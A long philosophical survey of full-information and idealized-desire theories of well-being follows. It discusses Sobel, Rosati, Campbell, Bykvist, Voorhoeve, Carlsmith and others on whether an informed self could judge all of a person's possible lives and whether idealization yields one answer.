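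Even the tasting test does more than supply accurate information. It also involves deciding which occasions count, though it doesn't assume that any flavour is best. Toothpaste changes the taste of orange sorbet, so someone who eats the sorbet straight after brushing learns accurately what it is like to eat it then. The expert gets rid of the toothpaste because the question is which flavour the person likes on ordinary occasions.

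The decision is harder with a person's character than with ice cream. Suppose a depressed man turns down an invitation to a party. If he would enjoy himself once he arrived, his forecast is wrong, and Sobel's argument supports correcting it. If his depression would spoil the party for him, his forecast is accurate, and a theorist who asks what he would want without the depression is changing him rather than informing him. There may be excellent reasons to treat the depression, and the man may want to be rid of it himself, in which case a subjectivist can appeal to that desire. But the need for an accurate forecast doesn't justify consulting a version of him without depression.

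Some improvements in reasoning are easier to justify. To picture ten years as a surgeon accurately, a person has to work out how the hours would affect their friendships and hold several possibilities in mind at once. Sobel's argument therefore supports giving the idealized self as much reasoning power as it needs to understand the options. The argument also seems to allow correcting mistakes about means, since someone who boards the wrong bus for the beach never wanted to ride that bus for its own sake.

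Sobel also mentions a more ambitious argument. Desires can't be true or false, but beliefs can, and we use reason to correct them. A person whose desires respond to all the facts is therefore more rational, because reason influences her desires as much as it can, and giving more authority to a more rational person is hardly arbitrary. Sobel sets this argument aside because it doesn't fit what subjectivists have asked for. Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis required only accurate imagination. If they had aimed to make people as rational as possible, they would have had no reason to stop there. Hallvard Lillehammer raised the further worry that "rational" is itself an evaluative word, so subjectivists who hope to explain value in purely factual terms can't use it without explaining it too.

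### Subjectivists who do not idealize

Some subjectivists reject Enoch's assumption that a theory based on actual desires will give hopeless answers. In 1999, Mark Murphy defended a simple desire theory, on which a person's good is the satisfaction of the desires they actually have. He argued that the familiar counterexamples don't make it necessary to require that those desires be informed.

Many of the counterexamples involve desires for means. Donald Hubin's view, as Sobel describes it, counts only actual intrinsic desires, those a person has for something for its own sake. The man with the petrol wants a pleasant drink, and swallowing petrol won't give him one. If he is disappointed, that is a sign that he never had an intrinsic desire for what was in the glass. Enoch asks Hubin what he also asks idealizers, which is why only some desires should count. Hubin seems to have a decent answer.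 People want a means for the sake of something else, so getting the means without that other thing gives them nothing they were after.

In a 2005 article, Chris Heathwood accounts for mistaken desires without excluding any of them, by distinguishing what is good for someone in itself from what is good for them overall. Lonnie craves a glass of milk, and on this view drinking it benefits him somewhat, because he gets what he wants. But the milk makes him ill for hours, and all that time he strongly wants not to feel ill. Drinking it frustrates far more desire than it satisfies, so it is bad for him overall. Heathwood therefore reaches Railton's verdict by adding up what happens to Lonnie's own desires, without appealing to Lonnie-Plus.

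Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, describes the argument of a 2019 paper that subjectivists needn't appeal to the attitudes people would have if they were fully informed or fully rational. On the view the paper defends, which Lin calls same-world subjectivism, how well a life would go for someone depends on the attitudes they would have *in that life*. For example, someone who never tries pineapple has no desire for it and misses nothing they want. If they do try it, they enjoy the taste and want more while they are eating, so that life contains an extra satisfied desire and goes slightly better. The young man in the monastery can compare life as a monk with life as a cook in the same way, by how well each would satisfy the desires he would have while living it, even though as a cook he would be no better informed than most cooks.

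This avoids counting a desire that nobody ever has, and the theorist need not imagine one mind that understands every possible life. But it makes a person's good depend heavily on how their life has shaped their desires. The contented man in Sidgwick's objection no longer wants anything better, so he gets nearly everything he wants. Derek Parfit described a more extreme case in 1984. Someone is injected with a drug that gives no pleasure but causes an overwhelming desire for another dose each morning, and they have a free lifetime supply. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction seems to improve this person's life enormously. A defender could reply that most people strongly want not to be addicts, and that this desire would remain frustrated. That reply fails if the drug also makes them happy to be addicted.

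A full-information account seems at first to do better here. Most people who understood both life on the drug and life off it would choose to stay off it. They would compare the two lives from a single point of view, whereas Heathwood and Lin assess each life by its own desires and then compare the totals. This advantage depends on whether anyone could occupy such a point of view.

Lin doesn't accept either kind of subjectivism, partly because nearly all existing versions have implausible implications about the well-being of newborn babies. Lin leans towards an objective-list theory but thinks the list probably includes something like desire satisfaction or achieving one's goals, so even an objective-list theorist may have to decide whether the relevant desires are actual or idealized.

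### Using idealization to find out what someone values

Dale Dorsey thinks both sides in this dispute have misunderstood what idealization is for. Most idealizers use it to replace a person's values with those of a better-informed self, but Dorsey uses it to identify what the actual person values, which may be hard to tell when their attitudes are confused or incomplete.

In Dorsey's theory, to value something is to believe that it is good for oneself. He distinguishes valuing from desiring, since a burnt-out doctor may still value her work after losing all desire to see patients. He also rejects Lewis's view that valuing is desiring to desire. A sedentary man may want to want to win a marathon, because the ambition would get him running, without valuing winning.

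Beliefs about one's own good can conflict. Suppose a woman believes that nothing is better for her than time with old friends, and also that she should accept every promotion, though each one leaves her less time for them. To find out what she values, we would have to make her beliefs coherent and work out what they imply. On Dorsey's view, this is the kind of idealization that subjectivism requires, and it gives an answer to Enoch. As with the ordinary watch, there is an independent fact to discover, which is what she values. But it is a fact about her own attitudes, which still make things good for her.

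But this kind of idealization does much less. Making my beliefs coherent won't teach me what pineapple tastes like, though it might reveal that I already think new pleasures are good for me. It also may not help a woman whose community has taught her that obedience is good for her, if that belief fits all her others. She might hold the belief without valuing obedience in any deeper sense, and Dorsey's theory has trouble accounting for this. His account also explains what is good for a person in terms of beliefs about what is good for that person, which would not satisfy someone like Railton, who hoped to explain the notion in other terms.

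### A less demanding standard for economists

Economists use preferences to judge whether policies make people better off, so they need a standard they can apply. Roberto Fumagalli's 2025 article, *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, proposes one that falls between people's actual preferences and the preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited intelligence. He defines informed preferences as those people can form from accurate information and careful judgement. These preferences may rest on incomplete information and needn't be perfectly consistent. How much a person has to know can vary with the person and the choice, so choosing a sandwich would presumably require less knowledge than choosing an operation.

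Fumagalli defends this standard against five objections. Robert Sugden and his colleagues object that economists who try to remove errors from people's preferences imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, with a set of true preferences. Another objection is that nobody could reconstruct these preferences from people's actual choices. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson question the normative assumptions, and regard preferences as at most evidence of what makes people better off. The remaining critics say that the term "preference" is too ambiguous, or would replace it with another concept. Fumagalli concludes that such criticisms cast doubt on theories of actual preferences and of perfectly idealized ones, but not on theories of informed preferences.

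Lowering the standard helps with the first two objections. A doctor can explain the two medicines to Harsanyi's pneumonia patient and see which one he asks for, without having to believe in a perfectly rational patient inside him. Lowering the standard helps less with Ben McQuillin and Sugden's complaint that the notions of complete information and unlimited cognition are "inescapably normative", because someone still has to decide how much information is enough. If people have enough when they want what is good for them, the theory has assumed an independent good, and Enoch's argument applies. Sobel's argument suggests a better answer, that people know enough when learning more about what the option is like wouldn't change whether they want it.

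Fumagalli also requires a degree of consistency, which needs a separate justification. Someone might prefer the beach to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the beach. She may know exactly what each holiday would be like, so more information won't necessarily make her preferences consistent. An economist needs her to rank the three, but that doesn't show that having a ranking would be better for her. She could restore consistency by giving up any one of the three preferences, and the requirement doesn't determine which.

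### Which improvements can a subjectivist defend?

Among the classic theories, Lewis's comes closest to what Sobel's argument supports, because it requires only full imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Harsanyi's requirement that people be in a fit state of mind to choose is partly defensible. It makes sense to calm a patient who is too frightened to take in what the doctor says, but it is harder to justify consulting a braver version of a timid patient who fully understands the operation and still doesn't want it.

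Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy has a similar weakness. The smoker who keeps thinking about lung disease may lose his desire to smoke because he finally appreciates the danger, or because the repetition has put him off, as can happen with a song heard too often. Brandt counts the desire as irrational either way, but Sobel's argument applies only if the smoker has come to see smoking more accurately. Railton's advisor has all the facts and unlimited powers of thought, which is far more than anyone needs to choose a drink. Choosing between whole lives might justify such powers, if forecasting those lives accurately requires them.

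The difference matters most when information and changes of character would lead to the same advice. If the lawyer would prefer teaching once she knew what both jobs were like, a subjectivist can say that teaching would be better for her. But suppose she would prefer it only after becoming more patient and less ambitious, and she doesn't want to change in these ways. To say that teaching would still be better for her because of that preference, the subjectivist would need to explain why the desires she would have after changing should settle what is good for her now, without assuming that it is better to be patient or less ambitious.

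## Could anyone know what all their possible lives would be like?

To compare law with teaching, the lawyer's informed self needs to know what both careers would be like for her. But on a full-information account, her good depends on how her informed self would rank all the lives she could have led, including those of a nun, a sailor and a farmer with six children. Between 1988 and 1995, several philosophers questioned whether even an idealized self, free of ordinary limits on time and intelligence, could know what all these lives would be like. Sobel, who was one of them, later described the complaint as being about stuffing a single head with very different sorts of lives.

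### Learning about a life from a report

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the full-information approach is unworkable because some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

The simplest way to inform the idealized self would be to give it a written report on each life. The lawyer's report on teaching would cover the pupils, the pay, the marking and how tired she would be by the end of November. But Sobel thinks that no report can convey what some whole lives are like, just as no description of pineapple, however long, can convey its taste.

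Even a fact that words can convey may move someone more or less depending on whether it is represented in a sentence, a photograph or a graph. Velleman made this point in 1988 against Brandt, who wanted people to consider the relevant facts vividly. A smoker might be unmoved by a table of death rates but quit after seeing a picture of a diseased lung. Both represent the danger accurately, so accuracy doesn't determine which response should count. Vividness doesn't determine this either, since someone could produce an equally vivid picture of the pleasure of smoking.

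Living a life seems to solve both problems. It supplies the experience that the report leaves out, and it presents the facts as they would strike the person whose life it is, which is the presentation with the best claim to count.

### Living the lives one after another

Suppose the idealized self lives as a lawyer, goes back and lives as a teacher, and continues until it has lived every life open to the actual person, remembering all of them. After the first life, its memories keep it from experiencing the others as the actual person would. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) gives the example of someone who lives through 1963 in every possible life. The news of President Kennedy's assassination shocks them the first time, but after that they expect it.

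Remembering one life can keep an idealized self from learning what another is like. A monk may be at peace partly because he can't picture living anywhere but his monastery. An idealized self that remembers forty years as a cook wouldn't learn what that peace is like by living as the monk. If it lived as the monk first, it would bring those memories to its life as a cook. Repeating the lives wouldn't help, because each round would add more memories.

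Loeb objected that someone who kept living through lives might become bored, bitter or indifferent, which would affect the results. He also doubted that anyone could learn enough without spending lifetimes on it. A person who faces just thirty independent either-or choices has more than a billion possible lives. The number of lives is the smaller problem, because a hypothetical self can have as much time as the theory needs. Boredom is harder to assume away, because it results from the same experience that was meant to inform the self.

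### Forgetting each life and remembering them all at the end

Sobel thought the most plausible remedy was amnesia. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe his model, the idealized self lives one life, forgets it completely, then lives the next, and so on. It therefore experiences each life without memories of the others, so when it lives as a monk, it doesn't remember having been a cook. After it has lived every life, the amnesia ends and it remembers them all. The difficulties arise when these memories return.

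Suppose the self has lived one life as a devout nun and another as a cheerful atheist. When the memories return, it remembers kneeling at dawn with complete conviction and also being sure that nobody was listening. It has to judge both lives from a point of view that neither woman had. It can remember that prayer consoled the nun, but it may not be able to feel that consolation again, because it no longer simply believes what she believed. Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life can be very different from living it, so a self that has lived every life may still be in no position to judge them. Velleman's problem also applies here, because the self now has only memories to go on, and the way a memory represents events can make the same events more or less appealing.

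Sobel also suggested that the process might drive the idealized self insane. Theorists could require that self to stay sane, just as they already require it to reason well. Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that no suitable self may exist, because anybody who could cope with the process might be too unlike the actual person to set the standard for her good.

The worry about sanity is a guess about minds nobody has met, and it seems weaker than the worry about recall. A theorist can imagine a self with an enormous memory and great composure, but everything we know about how experience changes people's desires comes from ordinary minds. The more extraordinary the imagined mind, the less basis anyone has for saying what it would want for someone who is a lawyer.

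### Appreciating a life takes a certain character

Rosati argued in 1995 that a person needs certain traits, as well as experience, to appreciate a life. If she is right, no improvement in memory will be enough. Norlin explains her argument by comparing a life of sympathetic attention to other people with a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between these lives means deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or suppress them, and a person must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life. An obtuse man might tell his friends their faults and sleep well, while a sympathetic woman who tried to live that way would lie awake thinking about their faces. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference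 between them.

Noggle (1999) argues in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that, to remain neutral, the idealized self would have to consider every option with every personality, education and outlook that the person could acquire. A man has no desire to go to the opera because he has never been, so the theorist imagines him with the experience, and with training if the taste requires it. Another man is too shy to enjoy being a comedian, or too impatient to appreciate being a parent, so the theorist has to change his character too. But a more spiritual version of this man might want a life of meditation, while a more worldly one might want a business degree, and the theorist has no standard for correcting characters that is neutral in the way truth is for correcting beliefs.

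This causes trouble for subjectivists who idealize only for the sake of accuracy. They can justify telling a depressed man what a party would be like, but not replacing his temperament. If Rosati is right, he may be unable to grasp what life without depression would be like unless the depression lifts. The theorist then has to leave the man's forecast inaccurate or change the character whose responses were meant to determine his good. Beaulieu replies to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that the changes full information brings about are beneficial. But a subjectivist who defines a person's good by the informed self's desires can't yet say which changes are beneficial.

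It is uncertain how often appreciating a life depends on one's character. A woman who was painfully shy at fifteen can often say at forty what it was like, and people read novels partly to understand characters unlike their own. Norlin notes that Rosati doesn't demonstrate that an ideal advisor is impossible, only that trying to imagine one raises vexing problems. That seems right, but the woman of forty isn't a neutral judge, since she may clearly remember her dread of speaking in class and have largely forgotten how much she enjoyed being alone. The same doubt applies to Mill's judges, who are meant to know both the higher and the lower pleasures. Someone who has come to love poetry may no longer get as much from the pleasures he gave up for it.

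A defender could say that this takes the idealized self too literally. On a reading that Noggle considers, the idealized self is only a metaphor for the preferences a person would have if they were informed in various ways, with each psychology they could develop. Nobody then has to hold all the lives in one mind, but the theorist has to explain how a great many separate sets of preferences combine into one answer.

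### Does judging a life require knowing what it is like?

Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis, rejected the claim that some lives can be judged only from experience. He found it hard to see how knowing what something is like could be "evaluative in any important sense". He thought an idealized self could assess a life without error from facts stated in words, and wouldn't need to adopt the perspective of the person living it.

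Tupa is right that knowing what something is like is different from judging it. Two people may know equally well how it feels to sing in front of a crowd, though only one of them wants to do it. But Sobel's argument works even if the knowledge includes no judgement, because a preference formed without that knowledge, like indifference to pineapple in someone who has never tasted it, still isn't a response to the thing itself.

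Tupa's reply is more convincing for aims that have little to do with how a life feels. A historian can have a well-informed preference for her book to be accurate without living through the years of research.

Another way to defend the written report is to include the person's own reactions in it. A woman who learns that she would love pineapple has a good reason to try it, even though she can't yet imagine the taste. This works because eating pineapple will hardly change her. But if she is a sympathetic person, she might learn from a report on the obtuse life that she would be pleased with that life while living it and appalled by it as she is now. She would then know both reactions, but not which of them determines whether the obtuse life would be good for her.

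### Comparing two lives at a time

According to Shemmer, Sobel and Rosati both argue that the informed self could decide between different ways of experiencing an event only by occupying conflicting points of view at the same time, which nobody can do. Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against the standard version of Railton's theory.

Campbell replies that people can compare two experiences without fully appreciating both at once. He concedes that nobody could fully appreciate both a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and, at the same moment, a sadist's delight in causing it. But the same is true of the tastes of chocolate and strawberry ice cream, which people compare without difficulty.

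His own proposal is a version of the amnesia model. The idealized self enters a life and experiences it from the inside, with no memory of having been anyone else. Afterwards it wakes as if from a dream, remembering accurately how each moment felt. It compares lives in pairs, as many times as it likes, and asks which felt better on the whole. The more satisfying life gets two points and the other gets none. If the self can't tell which was more satisfying, each gets one point. After comparing every pair, it ranks the lives by their total points.

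The method needs points because lives that are too close to tell apart don't always form separate groups. Suppose the self can't tell X from Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. X has three points, Y has two and Z has one, so Y correctly ranks between them. If every life has some real level of satisfaction, and the self misses only differences below a certain size, this method will never rank a less satisfying life above a more satisfying one.

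But preferences don't always fit on a single scale. For the woman whose preferences between the beach, the mountains and the city go round in a circle, each holiday would win one comparison and lose one. All three would tie on two points, even though she has a clear preference within each pair.

Campbell avoids this problem because he ranks lives only by how satisfying they feel, which he distinguishes from a person's well-being as a whole. He argues that how good an experience feels is part of the experience, so all idealized selves should agree about it, whatever their values. Even a laboratory rat might be able to make such judgements by pressing levers. He also accepts that an idealized self might not want the actual person to have the most satisfying life, since that could be life as a serial killer.

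But a full-information account depends on what the idealized self would want, so the comparison with ice cream helps Railton less than it helps Campbell. The philanthropist and the sadist pose a problem because they have different standards, and they would still differ however well the self remembered each life. Campbell considers an idealized self who is obtuse whenever he wakes, and suggests that experiencing so many other perspectives would wear down his obtuseness. Perhaps it would, but then informing him has also made him more sympathetic, and he will presumably judge the obtuse life more harshly as a result.

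Sobel has since become less sure of his argument. Bramble's review of *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel's 2016 collection of essays, describes a new postscript to the 1994 article, in which Sobel suggests that comparing some pairs of futures in series might be enough, without comparing every future with every other. This would make the task much smaller and perhaps protect the idealized self's sanity. It would do less to answer Rosati, whose objection arises even with just two lives, the sympathetic one and the obtuse one. Connecting them through a chain of lives, each a little less sympathetic than the one before, might require a slightly different judge for each step, and the separate judgements needn't add up to a comparison of the two ends.

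The postscript also mentions theories that, like Heathwood's and Lin's, assess each life separately by the desires the person would have in it. A life might score 74 percent for desire satisfaction, for example, and the theorist could compare that with another life's score. No one would then have to hold all the lives in mind at once, but the problem of the contented addict would remain. Bramble is unpersuaded by either suggestion. He doubts that paired comparisons could produce even a reasonably detailed ranking of someone's possible lives. He also asks how a person's preferences about their actual life could be informed enough to have authority if the person knows little about the alternatives.

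### How accurate does the comparison have to be?

Campbell thinks critics make "inflated demands of accuracy". People trust their comparisons of meals and films even though memory is unreliable, and the idealized self in his theory would be much more accurate. He therefore thinks a theory of a person's good doesn't need a judge who never makes a mistake.

How much a distorted memory matters depends on whether the idealized self's verdict is evidence of what is good for a person or constitutes it. If the verdict is evidence, a slight distortion makes it slightly less reliable. But if the verdict constitutes her good, there is no independent fact for it to approximate. If the returning memories made life at sea seem a little more glamorous than it was, and the self therefore ranked sailing above teaching, sailing would be better for her because of that distortion.

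A subjectivist can appeal to the verdict the self would give if its memories were perfectly accurate. The critics doubt that anyone could remember conflicting lives in this way, but an impossible condition can still be useful. Physicists reason about frictionless surfaces, which don't exist, because real surfaces behave more like them as friction decreases. If a person's preferences similarly settled down as she learned more, the point they were approaching could define her good even though she would never reach it.

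It seems plausible that a person's preferences about holidays would settle, since a few facts about the price and the weather may be enough, but less plausible that their preferences about whole lives would. If living one life can change how a person sees another, each additional life might upset the ranking of all the earlier ones, and the preferences might never settle.

King (2019), in another review of *From Valuing to Value*, finds it frustrating that Sobel defends full-information idealization late in the book after giving it a "bleak prognosis" near the beginning. The two positions are compatible, since there can be a good reason to want an accurate forecast even if nobody could have a complete one. But a subjectivist who accepts that reason still has to explain what is good for a person when no complete forecast is possible.

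### Asking for less information

One response is to require the idealized self to know less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means knowing everything about one's options. He suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which it means knowing everything the person is capable of knowing. She refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Murphy, who defends a theory based on actual desires, also thought that a more modest requirement might escape Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms.

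In *David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, Elson makes a related point about reasons for action: correcting someone's false beliefs requires much less than giving them every true one. The woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart may need to learn several facts about him, but she doesn't need to have lived as a sailor.

Modest information therefore deals with many of the cases that made idealization attractive, but it is less satisfactory as a definition of a person's good. Loeb objected that if the relevant information is limited to the science of a person's own day, what is good for that person depends on the state of science. Suppose people in a town in 1800 prefer clear well water to muddy river water. The well carries typhoid, but nobody alive could have found this out. On the modest definition, the well water is better for them, even though it is killing them, until someone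 discovers that bacteria cause typhoid.

Limiting the idealized self to what the person's own mind can grasp raises a similar difficulty. If the young man in the monastery can't imagine life as a cook, that inability helps set the standard for what is good for him, although his case was one of the reasons for looking beyond what people actually want. And if another monk had the same tastes and prospects but a better imagination, different things might be good for him.

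A theorist could instead ask for all the *relevant* information, meaning anything that would change what the person wants. This gives the right answer about the well, because the townspeople would stop preferring its water if they knew about the typhoid. But the monk has all the relevant information only if nothing more he could learn would change his mind, and he could learn more by living as a cook. So the definition brings back the full-information standard it was meant to replace. A friend advising the monk can stop once further facts seem unlikely to matter, but a theorist defining his good can't, because those facts may still matter.

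The remaining option is to keep the full standard and accept gaps in it. When no single self could appreciate both lives, the theorist can say that neither is better for the person. Some vagueness is acceptable in a definition, and a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. Few people would object if the gaps affected only choices between similar jobs. But the gaps are most likely to appear between lives that require very different characters, such as the monastery and the kitchen, and these are often the choices people most want help with.

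## Does idealizing a person give one answer or many?

Suppose a theorist overcame the problems with memory and character, so that a fully informed self could rank all of a person's possible lives. That ranking would settle what is good for her only if she had one such self, or if all of them agreed. But her informed self at twenty-five might disagree with her informed self at fifty. Either might have reached different views if it had learned the same facts in another order or resolved its conflicting desires differently. Her preferences may also depend on which life she goes on to lead. Any of these differences could leave her good indeterminate, with no single correct answer about which life is best for her.

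### A different advisor for every year

Sobel raised the problem of changing outlooks in his 1994 article. Muehlhauser and crazy88 call it the "too many voices" objection. They explain that as a person's outlook changes, the views of her fully informed self change too. She therefore has a series of idealized selves, and they may give conflicting advice.

Suppose a woman of twenty-five is deciding whether to join the merchant navy. She loves risk and hates routine, and she would still want to go if she knew everything about life at sea. By fifty she will care most about a settled home and old friends, whether or not she goes. Her older self, if equally informed, would want her to have stayed ashore. Both informed selves know about the storms, the pay and the friendships that lapse, but they disagree because their characters differ.

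One reply is to consult only the informed version of the person as she is when she chooses. This works for choosing lunch, since nobody thinks her tastes at fifty should decide what she eats at twenty-five. But going to sea will affect her for decades, and it is unclear why her younger self should set the standard for years when her tastes will have changed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think that privileging any one moment is ad hoc. They also point out that we would need an argument to show that all the selves agree.

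The remaining option is to combine the selves' views, as Pettigrew (2018) does in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. This requires comparing how much the woman wants adventure at twenty-five with how much she wants a home at fifty, which is about as hard as comparing the desires of two different people. The theorist also has to decide how much each self counts. If every year counts equally, someone who lives to ninety will have her youth judged mostly by the standards of middle and old age.

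### Learning the same things in a different order

If an idealized self lives as a monk and as a cook, the order can affect how well it comes to know each life. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith suggests that the order could also affect what the self wants, even if it eventually learns everything.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose an altruist's full information includes both reading this novel and working for ten years in a hospice. If she reads the novel first, she may spend those years noticing mainly what she gives up for the work. If she reads it afterwards, she may find it shallow. She reads the same book and nurses the same patients in both cases, but the order may lead her to want quite different things for herself.

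Order ought to matter less for beliefs. If two detectives receive the same evidence in a different order and suspect different people, at least one of them has probably reasoned badly. A subjectivist can't say this about the two altruists, because on that view there is no independent fact about what they should want. The theorist might exclude the novel as a distorting influence, but the altruist would call its effect brainwashing before she read it and insight afterwards, so the theorist would have to choose which of her standards to apply.

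It is hard to tell how serious this problem is. Carlsmith points to the role of chance in ordinary life, where someone may meet a partner who loves the Stoics, move to Delaware with her and start reading Seneca. But people ordinarily learn little about the alternatives, and a self that learned everything might outgrow the influence of these accidents. No one has observed such a self, so we can say only that full information doesn't guarantee this.

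### Resolving conflicts in a different way

Full information may also leave a person with conflicting desires. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants a co-worker to fail but wishes she didn't. One way to idealize her is to remove the spiteful desire because she disapproves of it. But her disapproval is only another desire, and Carlsmith asks why it should take priority just because it is about a desire. Another procedure might keep the stronger desire, or the one that fits better with everything else she wants.

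A theorist could look for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes. Giving people information is the most plausible candidate, but it doesn't resolve conflicts like Harriet's. Facts about the world don't determine, for example, how much consistency is worth if it requires giving up something a person cherishes.

The idealization could instead use the procedure Harriet prefers, but she may be as divided about procedures as she is about her co-worker. Some people would also choose badly, perhaps by preferring a procedure that ends their inquiries early and leaves them with a comforting falsehood.

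We can't choose a procedure for idealizing Harriet by asking which one she would prefer if she were idealized, because that assumes we already know how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to choose one by using the best voting method. Nor is it enough for a procedure to produce a self that approves of it, because successful brainwashing would do that too.

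So the idealized selves may disagree about what is good for Harriet, and the ideal procedures for choosing among those selves may select different ones. In an exchange with a reader of the essay, Carlsmith calls these problems "divergence, meta-divergence". There is also no obvious point at which to stop idealizing. If ten copies of a person thought about a question for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step, someone could still ask why not a hundred copies or a billion years.

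This last difficulty may be less serious than it seems. If the copies' conclusions stopped changing after the first few centuries, nobody would need to say exactly how long they should think. Carlsmith allows that very different procedures might also reach roughly the same conclusions. But whether they would depends on the person's psychology, and a definition of what is good for her can't assume that they would.

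### Preferences that depend on the life chosen

Even if a theorist settled on one moment, one order and one procedure, a person's choice could still change her preferences. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who must decide whether to take a teaching job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever life she chose, she would then prefer it to the other and be glad she had chosen it.

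Bykvist's other example has the opposite pattern. A woman considering marriage knows that if she married, she would develop perfectionist standards that her own marriage would fail to meet, and she would prefer to be single. If she stayed single, her standards would be more relaxed and she would prefer to be married.

Bykvist thinks full information would remove some of these conflicts. A woman who wants to marry only if she will still want to be married afterwards will lose that desire when she learns that she won't. But people's ideals don't usually depend on this condition. Someone who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which he has stopped caring about honesty. A woman who thinks marriage is sacred might want to marry even though she knows she will come to dislike being married.

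Relying on her actual preferences doesn't help either, because they depend on what she does. The philosopher's life would be best for the first woman if she went to Oxford, and the fiddler's life if she went to Sweden. She would have to know which choice she was going to make before she could work out which was better, so the comparison couldn't help her decide.

The numbers below, which Bykvist uses for a case like the marriage example, illustrate his solution. A positive number means that a person likes a life as a whole, a negative number means that she dislikes it, and zero means that she is neutral.

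| | Her attitude to married life | Her attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

In each row she prefers the life she isn't leading. Bykvist compares only her attitudes to each life while she is leading it, which are −2 for marriage and 6 for staying single. Staying single is therefore better for her, even though she will always think that marriage would have been better. He concludes that the attitude a person would have to a life if she never led it doesn't affect how good that life is for her. There is no single point of view from which to compare the two lives, and each possible self's attitudes count only towards the value of its own life.

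One might object that the single woman's regret should count against staying single. Bykvist replies that the 6 already reflects it, because that number represents her attitude to her whole life, including any regret about not marrying.

But Bykvist's solution conflicts with the natural principle that if someone would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, the preferred life is better for her. Suppose that if she led the first life, she would rate it 0 and the second −2, and if she led the second, she would rate the first 8 and the second 6. She would prefer the first life either way. Bykvist still thinks the second is better for her, because she would like it while leading it (6) but would be neutral about the first while leading that one (0).

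In this example, the self that leads the second life rates *both* lives more highly, so it may just be easier to please. If so, Bykvist's method favours lives that make people less demanding. Heathwood and Lin have much the same problem with the contented addict. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes are already rational and autonomous, which may exclude the addict but wouldn't exclude someone whom a quiet life had made easily satisfied.

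He also assumes, for simplicity, that a person's attitudes never change during any one life. His solution therefore does not cover the woman who loves adventure at twenty-five and wants a settled home at fifty.

### The artist who might become a banker

Voorhoeve uses a similar example against Arneson, to show what goes wrong when people change their minds about which preferences they want to have.

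Paul is a struggling artist. He could go to business school and become a successful banker, but he would then lose all interest in art and care about succeeding in high finance instead. Paul finds this prospect awful. Voorhoeve represents Paul's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the outcome Paul considers worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes, and 1 is the outcome he considers best, being a successful artist who loves art.

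Paul rates his present life 0.8, meaning he would be as happy to keep it as to gamble on an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst. He rates only 0.3 the life of a successful banker who loves banking, but if he became that banker, he would rate that same life 1.

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, business school would make him better off, because his score would rise from 0.8 to 1. Voorhoeve objects that this standard ignores Paul's present interest in shaping what he will care about. Resources that helped him sustain his love of art would count as less valuable to him than resources that turned him into a contented banker.

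Judging Paul's whole life by his present preferences has the opposite problem. Once he was happily settled in banking, we would have to judge him by values he had given up and say that he was badly off. Averaging his preferences over the years doesn't avoid this. If he had loved art for thirty years and banking for ten, the average could imply that an evening class in art appreciation would be good for him, even though he now saw no value in it.

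Bykvist would judge each life by Paul's attitude while living it, so Voorhoeve's objection applies to him as well. He could answer that the artist's horror of banking is an ideal and has no bearing on how well Paul's life as a banker would go. That is true, but Voorhoeve argues that wanting to keep a commitment is part of having it. Someone who loves his partner wants both to spend time with her and to go on loving her. A theory that disregards such desires leaves out much of what people care about most.

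Voorhoeve's numbers are less convincing than the example. The 0.8 and the 1 belong to different scales, and each measures only how close Paul comes to what he would then consider the best outcome. Paul the banker may have a less ambitious idea of the best. But the artist and the banker would still disagree without the numbers.

Voorhoeve suggests that a public standard of welfare should instead use a list of things that people with different values recognize as important, such as health, leisure and family life. The list would include the conditions people need in order to keep or develop the values they want to have. This might work well for a government that has to compare many citizens, but it no longer defines each person's good by that person's own preferences.

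### Greenie's ideal selves

Idealization may produce several selves even when the person starts with a fairly clear set of values. *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) gives the example of Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation and close relationships, as many people do, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York or an investor in green technology in Brussels. Each life would give her more of some things and less of others. As an investor she could afford better medical care, while as a conservationist she might have closer friends.

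Horne argues that subjectivists must also consider that Greenie might flourish as a violent eco-terrorist, with loyal comrades, absorbing work and a powerful sense of purpose. She isn't considering this now, but perhaps only because she doesn't know how much it would suit her, just as someone who has never tasted pineapple may not know how much they would like it. Objectivists can say that there are reasons against killing people whatever Greenie wants. Subjectivists can agree that terrorism is morally wrong, but this doesn't show that it would be bad *for her*.

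If one ideal self could appreciate all these lives, it might find several of them equally attractive and have no way to choose between them. If no single self could appreciate them all, Greenie has several ideal selves, some of which would find each other repulsive. The eco-terrorist would despise the conservationist for doing so little, and the conservationist would be horrified by the eco-terrorist's violence.

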